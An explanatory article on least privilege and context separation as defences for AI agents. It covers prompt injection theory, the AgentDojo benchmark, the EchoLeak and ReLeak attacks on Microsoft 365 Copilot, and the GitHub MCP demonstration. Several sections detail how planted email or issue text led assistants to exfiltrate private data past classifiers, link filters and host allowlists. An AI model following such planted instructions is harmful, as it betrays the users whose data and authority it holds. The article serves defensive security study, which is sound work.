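# Least-privilege access and context separation for AI systems

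## What it means to put a boundary around an AI system

Least-privilege access and context separation are two ways of limiting the harm an AI system can do when it reads text from people its user has no reason to trust. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Context separation means keeping text from different sources apart, so that the system does not handle a stranger's text together with private data and the power to act on it. These limits matter because AI assistants now read email, web pages and shared documents while they have their users' permissions to search files, send messages and spend money. Both ideas come from ordinary computer security, and most attempts to build them into AI systems date from 2024 or later.

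### How an agent turns text into actions

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. For example, an email assistant might have tools to read the inbox, search the user's files and send mail. The user asks it to summarize the morning's messages.

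Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, the user's request and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it requests the inbox. The harness decides whether to run the function and, if so, runs it with the user's permissions and adds the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer context, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer.

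Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and includes a request to find a contract in the user's files and mail it to an outside address. After the first tool call, that text sits in the context below the user's request. If the model treats it as part of its task, it will request a file search and then a send. Both calls are well formed and use permissions the user granted, so the harness has no obvious reason to refuse them.

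In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, usually to get around the developer's rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the indirect form as the harder problem for agents with tools. The victim of an indirect attack is the user, who may never see the text that caused it.

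### Why natural language has no parameterized query

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by name might paste whatever the visitor types into a database command written in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the command. Parameterized queries prevent this by having the program send the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure, and the program supplies the text afterward. Because the parsing is already done, the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

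That cure requires a formal grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser separate a command from a value with certainty. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows (data that overruns into a program's control state) and cross-site scripting (a visitor's text that becomes code in someone else's web page). Attempts to recognize malicious input failed against the older attacks, and structural rules later contained them. English has no such structure to enforce. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

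Developers can wrap a stranger's message in markers and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data. They can also train models to prioritize instructions by source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes such training for models that receive text from system messages, developers, users and the web. These measures make attacks harder, but the markers are just more tokens in the input, and the model treats the marked text as data only with some probability.

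Even a perfect parser would leave a further difficulty, because users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in outside text. If the user writes "do what Maria asks in her last message", then Maria's request is the task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes an issue in a software project's tracker, finds that it depends on a second issue, and summarizes both. In their account, this differs from an injection in where the new text came from and how far it changes the task, neither of which can be determined from the wording alone.

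### Older rules for untrusted programs

The assistant in the example affects the world only through its harness, so a boundary can be placed there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component that requests actions, just as an operating system treats any program it runs. Under this approach, an injection that fools the model is not a security failure if the surrounding software blocks the forbidden message before it leaves.

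The rules for such software are about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out a list of design principles in 1975, and three of them recur throughout the work on agents:

- *Least privilege.* Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. An assistant that summarizes mail needs to read the inbox and does not need to send anything.
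- *Complete mediation.* The system must check every access to every object. A check on the send tool achieves little if the assistant can also pass data to a web address through some other tool.
- *Fail-safe defaults.* Access should depend on permission, with refusal as the default. A list of approved recipients follows this principle and a list of blocked ones does not. David C's warning about filters that look for known attack phrases rests on similar reasoning, since an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

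A component that performs these checks is a reference monitor. Under the classic definition, which Narisetty and colleagues credit to Anderson, the system must invoke the monitor on every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. In the email assistant, it would sit between the model's tool call and the tool. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, explains that the monitor cannot sit in the prompt because a single successful injection there can compromise both the check and the action it protects.

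Privilege separation applies least privilege within one program. Engineers divide the program into parts with different permissions, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not control the rest. One part of the email assistant might read the stranger's message but have no tools, while another has the send tool but never receives the message's text. It is hard to let the two parts exchange useful information without giving the stranger a way to influence how the send tool is used.

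The failure that all this should prevent also has an older name, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and Tymshare's staff had let it save them by giving it permission to write in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

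Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names did not solve this because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and someone without a capability for the billing file could not name it as a destination.

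The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority over files and mail, but it can follow instructions in a message from someone who has no such authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because a programmer could fix the compiler, but he thinks nobody can fully fix the model. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a stranger who can email the user but cannot search the user's files should not gain that ability through the assistant, so the assistant should not be able to search the files while the stranger's message is in its context.

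Deciding what permissions an agent needs is harder than it was for earlier software. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions once, at installation. An agent's job changes whenever the user types a new request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a tracker, then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs write access to a single comment box for the first request and no write access for the second. The software could clear the context between the two requests and set new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has gathered. Otherwise, it has to revise the permissions while untrusted text is still in the context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task and require explicit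 authorization for anything beyond it. Turning a loosely worded request into exact permissions remains a research problem.

### The lethal trifecta

A rougher test is to check only which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. The email assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent the stranger's message from leading to the theft of the contract. How much usefulness the user loses varies considerably with which one is removed.

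| Element removed | Change to the assistant | What a planted instruction could still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It receives one message at a time and cannot search files or other mail | Send mail in the user's name, without the user's secrets | Replies that draw on files or earlier mail |
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from senders the user trusts | Little, unless a trusted sender forwards it or loses control of an account | Help with mail from new contacts |
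| Outward communication | It cannot send mail, or sends only to approved recipients | Distort the summary, or change files if a tool permits it | Automatic replies to strangers |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends much the same restrictions for an email agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) and acknowledges that they make the agent less useful.

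Two of the rows are harder to achieve than they look. An inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, so an assistant that loses only its file search could still leak password resets and confidential correspondence. Outward communication is hard to block because it takes many forms. Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image from a remote server or offering a link for the user to click. An assistant without a send tool may therefore still leak data through an image or link in the summary it displays.

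### Actions and secrets

The trifecta concerns theft, a failure of confidentiality in which data reaches someone who should not have it. An injection can also damage integrity by corrupting information or causing an action the user did not want. For example, an assistant that deletes files on a stranger's instruction can harm the user without leaking any data.

To protect integrity, Narisetty and colleagues draw on a model by the computer scientist Kenneth Biba, in which a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer authorize sensitive actions. Software can enforce this rule at one place, the tool call. Secrets are harder to contain because they can leave inside legitimate calls. An assistant may have permission to read a contract and to write to a colleague, but the user may still not want the contract's terms in that particular message. A sandbox,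 in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a process can reach, does not control what the agent does with data it has already obtained. Tracking the data requires labels that record how far each item can be trusted and who may read it. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs and found that most controlled actions well but handled leaks poorly.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

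A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a fixed list of approved recipients. Its outcome does not depend on the model's judgement. A probabilistic control relies on a trained model or classifier, such as a filter that scores incoming mail for signs of injection, and fails some of the time.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a safeguard that works 99% of the time is weak protection for an AI system because an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. The same success rate would be excellent in many other fields. Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

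Models have since become much more resistant. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. These are large gains for users of such agents, but they don't guarantee safety. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent samples of what attackers do, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

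A model's failure rate also depends on the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attacks and an average of 3.77% against indirect ones. The lower figure is partly a result of training, because the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI had also used to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

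A recipient list blocks a stranger's address however many times an attacker tries it. But it enforces only the policy as written, so if the policy covers email and omits remote images, data can leak through images every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats whether a formal policy matches what the user meant as an open question, separate from enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the two kinds of control, since rules strict enough to stop every attack may also stop much of the work.

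### How AgentDojo measures a defence

To compare defences, researchers need to count both the attacks that succeed and the user tasks that the defence prevents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this that many later designs have used. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. These four settings include 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as counting a day's appointments or paying a bill from a file. The benchmark also defines 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to an outside account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The version in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has over 900 cases.

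In each case the benchmark plants the attacker's instructions where an outsider could plausibly have written them, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task with simulated tools that change the contents of a simulated inbox or bank account. Afterwards, ordinary code checks from the result whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

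The benchmark produces two scores. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, measured both with and without attacks. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The scores need to be read together, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but no utility. In the 2024 tests, some weak models also looked safe simply because they were not capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

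One defence in the original study was a simple form of least privilege. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it would need for the user's request, and the software withheld the others. Without a defence, similar attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in nearly half of cases; this tool filter cut the success rate to 7.5%. It worked because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required sending or changing something. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, and it works poorly when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has started the task. Restricting tools also cannot stop an injection that aims only to bias the answer, such as hidden text in a hotel listing that makes the assistant recommend that hotel.

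AgentDojo was designed for other researchers to extend with new attacks, but most published scores come from static tests, in which the attacks are fixed in advance. An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks around it, can give a very different result. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences this way. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive attack. Those defences worked on the model or its input. As of June 2026, nobody had tested deterministic controls on tool calls against an equally broad set of adaptive attacks.

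## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a stranger's email in the same context as private files

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's private data. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A year later, with no attacker involved, Copilot summarized confidential emails that its customers' policies should have kept from it.

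### How an outside email reaches the model

The model behind Copilot was not trained on a company's mail and files, so other software has to find the relevant ones for each question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, describes this method, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches for material related to the user's question and adds what it finds to the context, and the model answers from the combined text. If an employee asks about a project's status, the search might return a planning document, two messages from colleagues and an email from a supplier.

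The search relies on an index that covers the body and attachments of incoming mail. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the index includes text that the sender has hidden from human readers. An email can therefore enter the context even if the user has never opened it. This is why the researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw, although the attack began only when the user asked Copilot a question and the search returned the attacker's email. Shared mailboxes, such as a general address for customer enquiries, increase this exposure because Copilot can also read any that the user has permission to open.

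Copilot checks permissions during this process. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can retrieve only what the user may already read, so a colleague's private folder stays out of the results. But that check could not stop EchoLeak, because the user is allowed to read both the stranger's email, which is in their own mailbox, and an internal contract. The check does not cover who wrote each item or whether the two should be in the same context.

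Microsoft points out that this limit confines an injection to data the user can reach. An employee with years of mail and access to shared drives can still reach far more data than most questions require. Reddy and Gujral class the retrieval step itself as a breach of least privilege. Aim's researchers called the result an "LLM scope violation". They argued, as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

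### Four protections and why they failed

Microsoft had expected attackers to plant instructions in email. Using Aim's published account, Reddy and Gujral trace the attack through four protections, in this order:

1. *An injection classifier.* A trained model examined content for instructions aimed at Copilot. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier did not flag it.
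2. *A filter on links.* A web address can carry data, because the server receives the whole address when someone opens the link. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only some of the ways to write one. With this gap alone, the user would still have had to click.
3. *The handling of images.* To display an image, a browser requests it from its address without waiting for a click. The filter also missed some outside images, so an image address could carry the data as soon as the answer appeared.
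4. *A list of approved web hosts.* The browser would load images only from hosts on this list, and it blocked requests to the researchers' server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted the approved service, which passed the data on.

Of the four controls, only the classifier was probabilistic. The other three were fixed rules that failed because they were incomplete. The link filter did not cover every link notation, and the host list did not address what an approved service might do with a request. These gaps are easier to repair than a classifier's errors because an engineer can close them permanently.

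Copilot also could not send email by itself, so the attacker could not have it mail the data out. Instead, the data left when the browser displayed an answer, which required no approval because the system did not treat it as sending anything. The answer did not mention the attacker's email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link. Willison (2025) counted the case as another example of the lethal trifecta.

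In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that agents in general have a basic design flaw because they process trusted and untrusted data together. He said this could be remedied with either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly.

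Reddy and Gujral argue that software should never place outside email inline with internal documents and the user's question. Their proposed method, marking outside text with tags, is weaker than this principle because the outcome again depends on the model. Keeping the email out of the context altogether would remove that dependence, but Copilot would then miss some information the user needs.

### Severity, repair and known harm

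Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory. Gruss considered the repair very slow for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem.

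Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and notes that both describe a network attack that requires no privileges or user action.

There are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders would find this hard to check because, as Reddy and Gujral explain, the final request to the attacker could come from Microsoft's servers, in which case a customer's own network records might not show it. Aim did establish that the attack worked against a widely used product.

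### Confidential emails that Copilot should have skipped

Organizations that use Microsoft 365 can attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to emails and documents, and can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to block Copilot from processing items with a given label. In early 2026 this block failed for some email. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), in which Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue". Copilot Chat was picking up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

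Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, almost two weeks before that advisory. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The Office 365 IT Pros article describes a test of the policy after the fix had arrived, using a labelled message about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents, so the policy now protected the message's text but still let Copilot reveal that the message existed.

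Microsoft played down the consequences, saying in a statement to the BBC, quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. That is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages, but the user could already open those too.

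In the same statement, Microsoft also claimed that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is harder to accept, because customers' policies were still in place as settings but Copilot did not apply them to two folders. One was Sent Items, which holds every message a user sends, so this was a lapse in complete mediation. The Office 365 IT Pros article remarks that Sent Items would have been easy to test before release.

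In EchoLeak, text that should have had no authority steered the model. The label failure let protected text into the context without anyone trying to steer the model, so even a perfect injection classifier would not have helped. Working labels would have reduced the damage from EchoLeak, since Copilot cannot leak a document it never receives, but unlabeled content would have remained exposed.

The failures could also have compounded each other. Once a confidential draft is in the model's context, an instruction in a stranger's email in the same context can direct the model to that draft. No reports suggest that this happened, and Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak months earlier. The risk is still a good reason to keep sensitive text from an assistant even when its user is allowed to read it.

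### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw and promised further protections. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content before the model receives it. In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published an overview of its defences against indirect prompt injection, which it divides into three layers.

The first layer tries to prevent the model from following planted instructions. It uses carefully written system prompts and a technique called Spotlighting, which changes outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it all in a form the model can still read. The second layer uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, to detect planted instructions.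 Microsoft describes both layers as probabilistic and calls reliable detection an open research problem.

The third layer limits what a successful injection can do. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that some injections can succeed without harming customers. The measures include permissions and sensitivity labels, blocks on known routes for leaking data, and a requirement that users approve certain actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft classes fine-grained permissions as a deterministic control and cites the DLP policy as one way to restrict what Copilot reads. The label failure six months later occurred in this layer and showed that a deterministic control still depends on the code that applies it. Microsoft also mentions research on FIDES, a design in which labels follow data and determine which actions are allowed.

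Microsoft added two protections in 2026 that act before the model receives an email. A filter in Microsoft's Defender security software looks for injected instructions in incoming mail and quarantines suspicious messages as phishing. Office 365 IT Pros reports that the filter entered public preview in July, with general release planned for early September, and that it is on by default for customers with the more expensive licences. A DLP policy prevents Copilot from using external email in its answers, including messages that arrived before an administrator turned the policy on. The filter can miss a well-disguised message, as the classifier did in EchoLeak, but the policy depends only on where a message came from.

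In June 2026 the security firm Varonis described another attack, SearchLeak, which could steal emails and files from Copilot's enterprise search after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5.

On 3 December the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. Each began with an outside email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three exits:

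| Route out | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server, despite a sandbox meant to block network access | 17 September 2026 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed it | 11 November 2026 |
| Images | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the data | 15 November 2026 |

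Microsoft rated the code-execution flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three attacks. Cato knows of no real-world exploitation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

The image route closely resembles EchoLeak because in both, a Microsoft service made the final request on the attacker's behalf. The other two routes used Copilot's abilities to write files and run code. Blocking routes one at a time therefore means checking each new feature for ways it could leak data. Excluding external email should stop attacks of this type at the start, whichever routes are open. However, Copilot can then no longer use messages from customers and suppliers in its answers, and the protection works only if Copilot applies the policy to every folder.

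## The GitHub connector: an assistant holding a credential for every repository

In May 2025 the Zurich company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could get an AI assistant to publish information from a user's private repositories on GitHub. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Microsoft could fix Copilot's flaws on its own servers because it ran the whole product. Here the user had used a connector to link one company's assistant to another company's service, and GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its software.

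### How a connector uses a credential

The assistant and the connector communicated through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A connector, or MCP server, is a program that provides tools for a particular service. The AI application gets a list of tools from the connector and adds their descriptions to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the application passes the call to the connector, which sends a matching request to the service and returns the result.

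To reach private data, the connector needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, that ties its requests to an account. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *MAP*, a study of database connectors, that the connector usually reads the credential from its configuration, logs in once and sends every later request under that account. The credential normally stays out of the model's context, which makes it harder to leak. But the database checks only what the account may do, and it has no information about what the user wanted or which text led to the request.

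GitHub's connector has the same weakness. It is an open-source program, separate from the GitHub platform. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it could reach private repositories because it worked through the user's account.

### From a bug report to private data

Strangers can file issues, which are bug reports or requests, in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with several private repositories and a public one for a simple Pac-Man game. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the game. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop to look at the game's open issues.

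The model read the planted issue and used the same connector to fetch information from the private repositories. It then put that information in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* outlines a version of the attack that leaks the data through a comment.

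The researchers had set up the repositories themselves and gave no success rate, so the demonstration showed only that the attack could work. They also promoted their own security products in the same post. Newer models resist such instructions much better, but the credential still gives access to the same repositories.

All the software that checked permissions worked as designed. GitHub accepted the issue because strangers may file issues on public projects. It released the private content and accepted the pull request because the owner's credential allowed both. Invariant Labs therefore attributed the problem to the design of the whole agent system rather than to a flaw in the connector's code.

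This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. The assistant used the owner's authority to do what the stranger who wrote the issue wanted. Answering the owner's question required only read access to public issues, which anyone has, but the credential also opened every private repository and permitted writing. David C's rule would have cut the assistant's access to the stranger's level, so it could have summarized the issue but not opened anything private.

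The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), blames "blanket access" and a lack of finer permissions. But GitHub already let users create an access token (a digital key) for a single repository, as the commenter losvedir pointed out in *GitHub MCP exploited*. The setup worked just as well with a broad token, so users had little reason to make a narrow one.

### What each remedy costs

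Five remedies would each have interrupted the attack at some point:

| Remedy | Effect on the GitHub attack | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The assistant could read private repositories but could not open the pull request | Comments and code changes made by the assistant |
| Token for chosen repositories | Repositories outside the list would stay closed | Work outside the list, and time spent managing tokens |
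| One repository per session | After reading the issue, the assistant could not open another repository | Tasks that involve two repositories |
| Short-lived permissions for the task | Permission to read public issues would cover neither the private files nor the pull request | Recurring tasks that run without the user |
| User confirmation | The user could refuse the private read or the pull request | Attention to every call |

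An assistant in read-only mode can still leak private data if it has other connectors. A web search, for example, changes nothing, but its query can contain that data. Microsoft therefore suggests automatic approval for read-only tools that stay within a closed system. Read-only tools that reach outside the system could run only when everything sent to them is already public.

GitHub itself enforces a token's limits, so they hold even if the assistant and the connector both fail. But they protect private repositories only if the user keeps those repositories off the token's list while the assistant is reading public ones. A developer who works with both kinds would probably list both and be as exposed as before. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this reason.

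The company instead proposes limiting the assistant to one repository per session. Software between the assistant and the connector compares each call with earlier ones and blocks it if it targets a different repository. The first call determines the repository, so the user does not have to choose one in advance. Invariant Labs promises "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but a developer who is changing both a library and a program that uses it would need two sessions if they are in different repositories. The rule also does not protect integrity, since an injection could still damage the repository in use. Microsoft and GitHub have since added labels to the connector's results that support a more flexible rule.

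Limiting what a short-lived permission allows matters more than how soon it expires. A token that expires after ten minutes is less useful to a thief, but the planted issue took effect within one session, while the token was still valid. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version, "adaptive least privilege," in which the agent receives a permission when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterward. The Forum lists this as an open research question and notes its drawback for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new mail.

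Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call by default, so the attack could go unnoticed only if the user had chosen "Always Allow" or had stopped reading the requests. Invariant Labs states that many users choose "Always Allow", but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, and neither gives a figure. According to the NSA, a connector that the user has already approved can also often gain new abilities without further approval.

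GitHub (2025) later announced a partial remedy in August, saying that its connector would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan would probably not have caught the material in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad does not look like a password.

For the request in the demonstration, a token without access to private repositories would have been the least disruptive protection. Reading the game's issues required no private data, so the owner would have lost nothing. The choice is harder when a task needs both private files and text from strangers.

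### How many connectors ask for too much access

The demonstration assumed a broad credential, and such credentials appear to be common. Ma and colleagues searched 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections, found 272 for SQL databases and retrieved the code of 254. They compared the access specified in each MCP server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, using three levels of access (reading data, changing data and administering the database). They counted a server as over-permissioned if its instructions specified a higher level than its code used.

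By this measure, 207 of the 254 connectors (81.5%) requested too much access. Forty-seven requested the most powerful account or every available privilege, although 31 of those contained only commands to read or add records. One connector recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. The code of 46 connectors (18.1%) also contained credentials, visible to anyone who downloaded it.

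These figures measure the access developers request, not what users grant, and a careful user may set up a narrower account than the instructions suggest. The comparison also leaves out queries configured only when the connector runs, some of which might need the extra access. On the other hand, the study misses some excess access because it uses only three levels. For example, a connector that can read every table but needs only one does not count as over-permissioned.

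Excessive permissions are also common in ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 applications built from small cloud functions and found that 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable. The cloud study suggests that finer controls help but still leave many unnecessary permissions. When developers set permissions for a whole application, 74% of the permissions were unnecessary, compared with 41% when they set them for each function.

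Excess permissions add up when an assistant has several connectors. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools. Developers also request more permissions as they add features and keep them after retiring those features.

In a test, Ma and colleagues gave a connector meant only for data analysis a credential with administrative rights, and hostile text in the context led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's log recorded the deletion as a normal action by an authorized account.

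Their remedy, MAP, is a check that runs on the database's host computer, outside the connector. An administrator gives each connector process *p* a ceiling P(*p*), which is one of the three levels. MAP determines the level C(*m*) of every command *m* and allows the command only if C(*m*) ≤ P(*p*). In tests with 123 working connectors, the check added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. MAP cannot restrict which tables a connector reads, so it would not stop a leak that required only read access.

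Giving each connector its own database account with narrow permissions would achieve much of this without new software, and Ma and colleagues call it a strong baseline. However, the connector's operator and the database's operator have to coordinate to set it up, and several connectors often share an account, so the database cannot distinguish their requests.

### Whose identity should an agent use?

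The same difficulty arises between an agent and its user. MCP mainly grants access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to a service without revealing a password. The person logs in to an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading files. The server then issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. How well this works depends on whose identity the agent uses.

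An agent acts as the user when it has the user's password or personal key, or runs under the user's account on a computer. The service cannot tell the agent from the user, so its log attributes everything to the user. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that this undermines accountability, particularly for payments and health records. If the agent has an ordinary API key (a fixed string that a program sends to a service), scopes cannot limit its access because such keys have none.

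A restricted delegate acts for the user with part of the user's access. OAuth suits this arrangement, and a scope can easily permit reading while excluding writing. But a scope usually specifies a type of operation but not its purpose, so a token for reading files works whether the user or a planted issue prompted the read. The Frontier Model Forum adds that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, whereas an agent is unpredictable and acts for someone else. Two newer extensions that NIST mentions address parts of this problem. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in more detail than a scope, and Transaction Tokens are meant to narrow permissions as one agent passes work to another.

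An agent can also have its own account, as an employee does. Administrators can then see what the agent did and shut it off without locking out a person. OAuth can issue tokens to a program acting on its own behalf, but their scopes describe the agent's access, not the user's. If the agent can read more than the user can, the user may obtain forbidden data by asking the agent for it, which makes the agent a confused deputy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) raises the related question of how a system can determine whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources.

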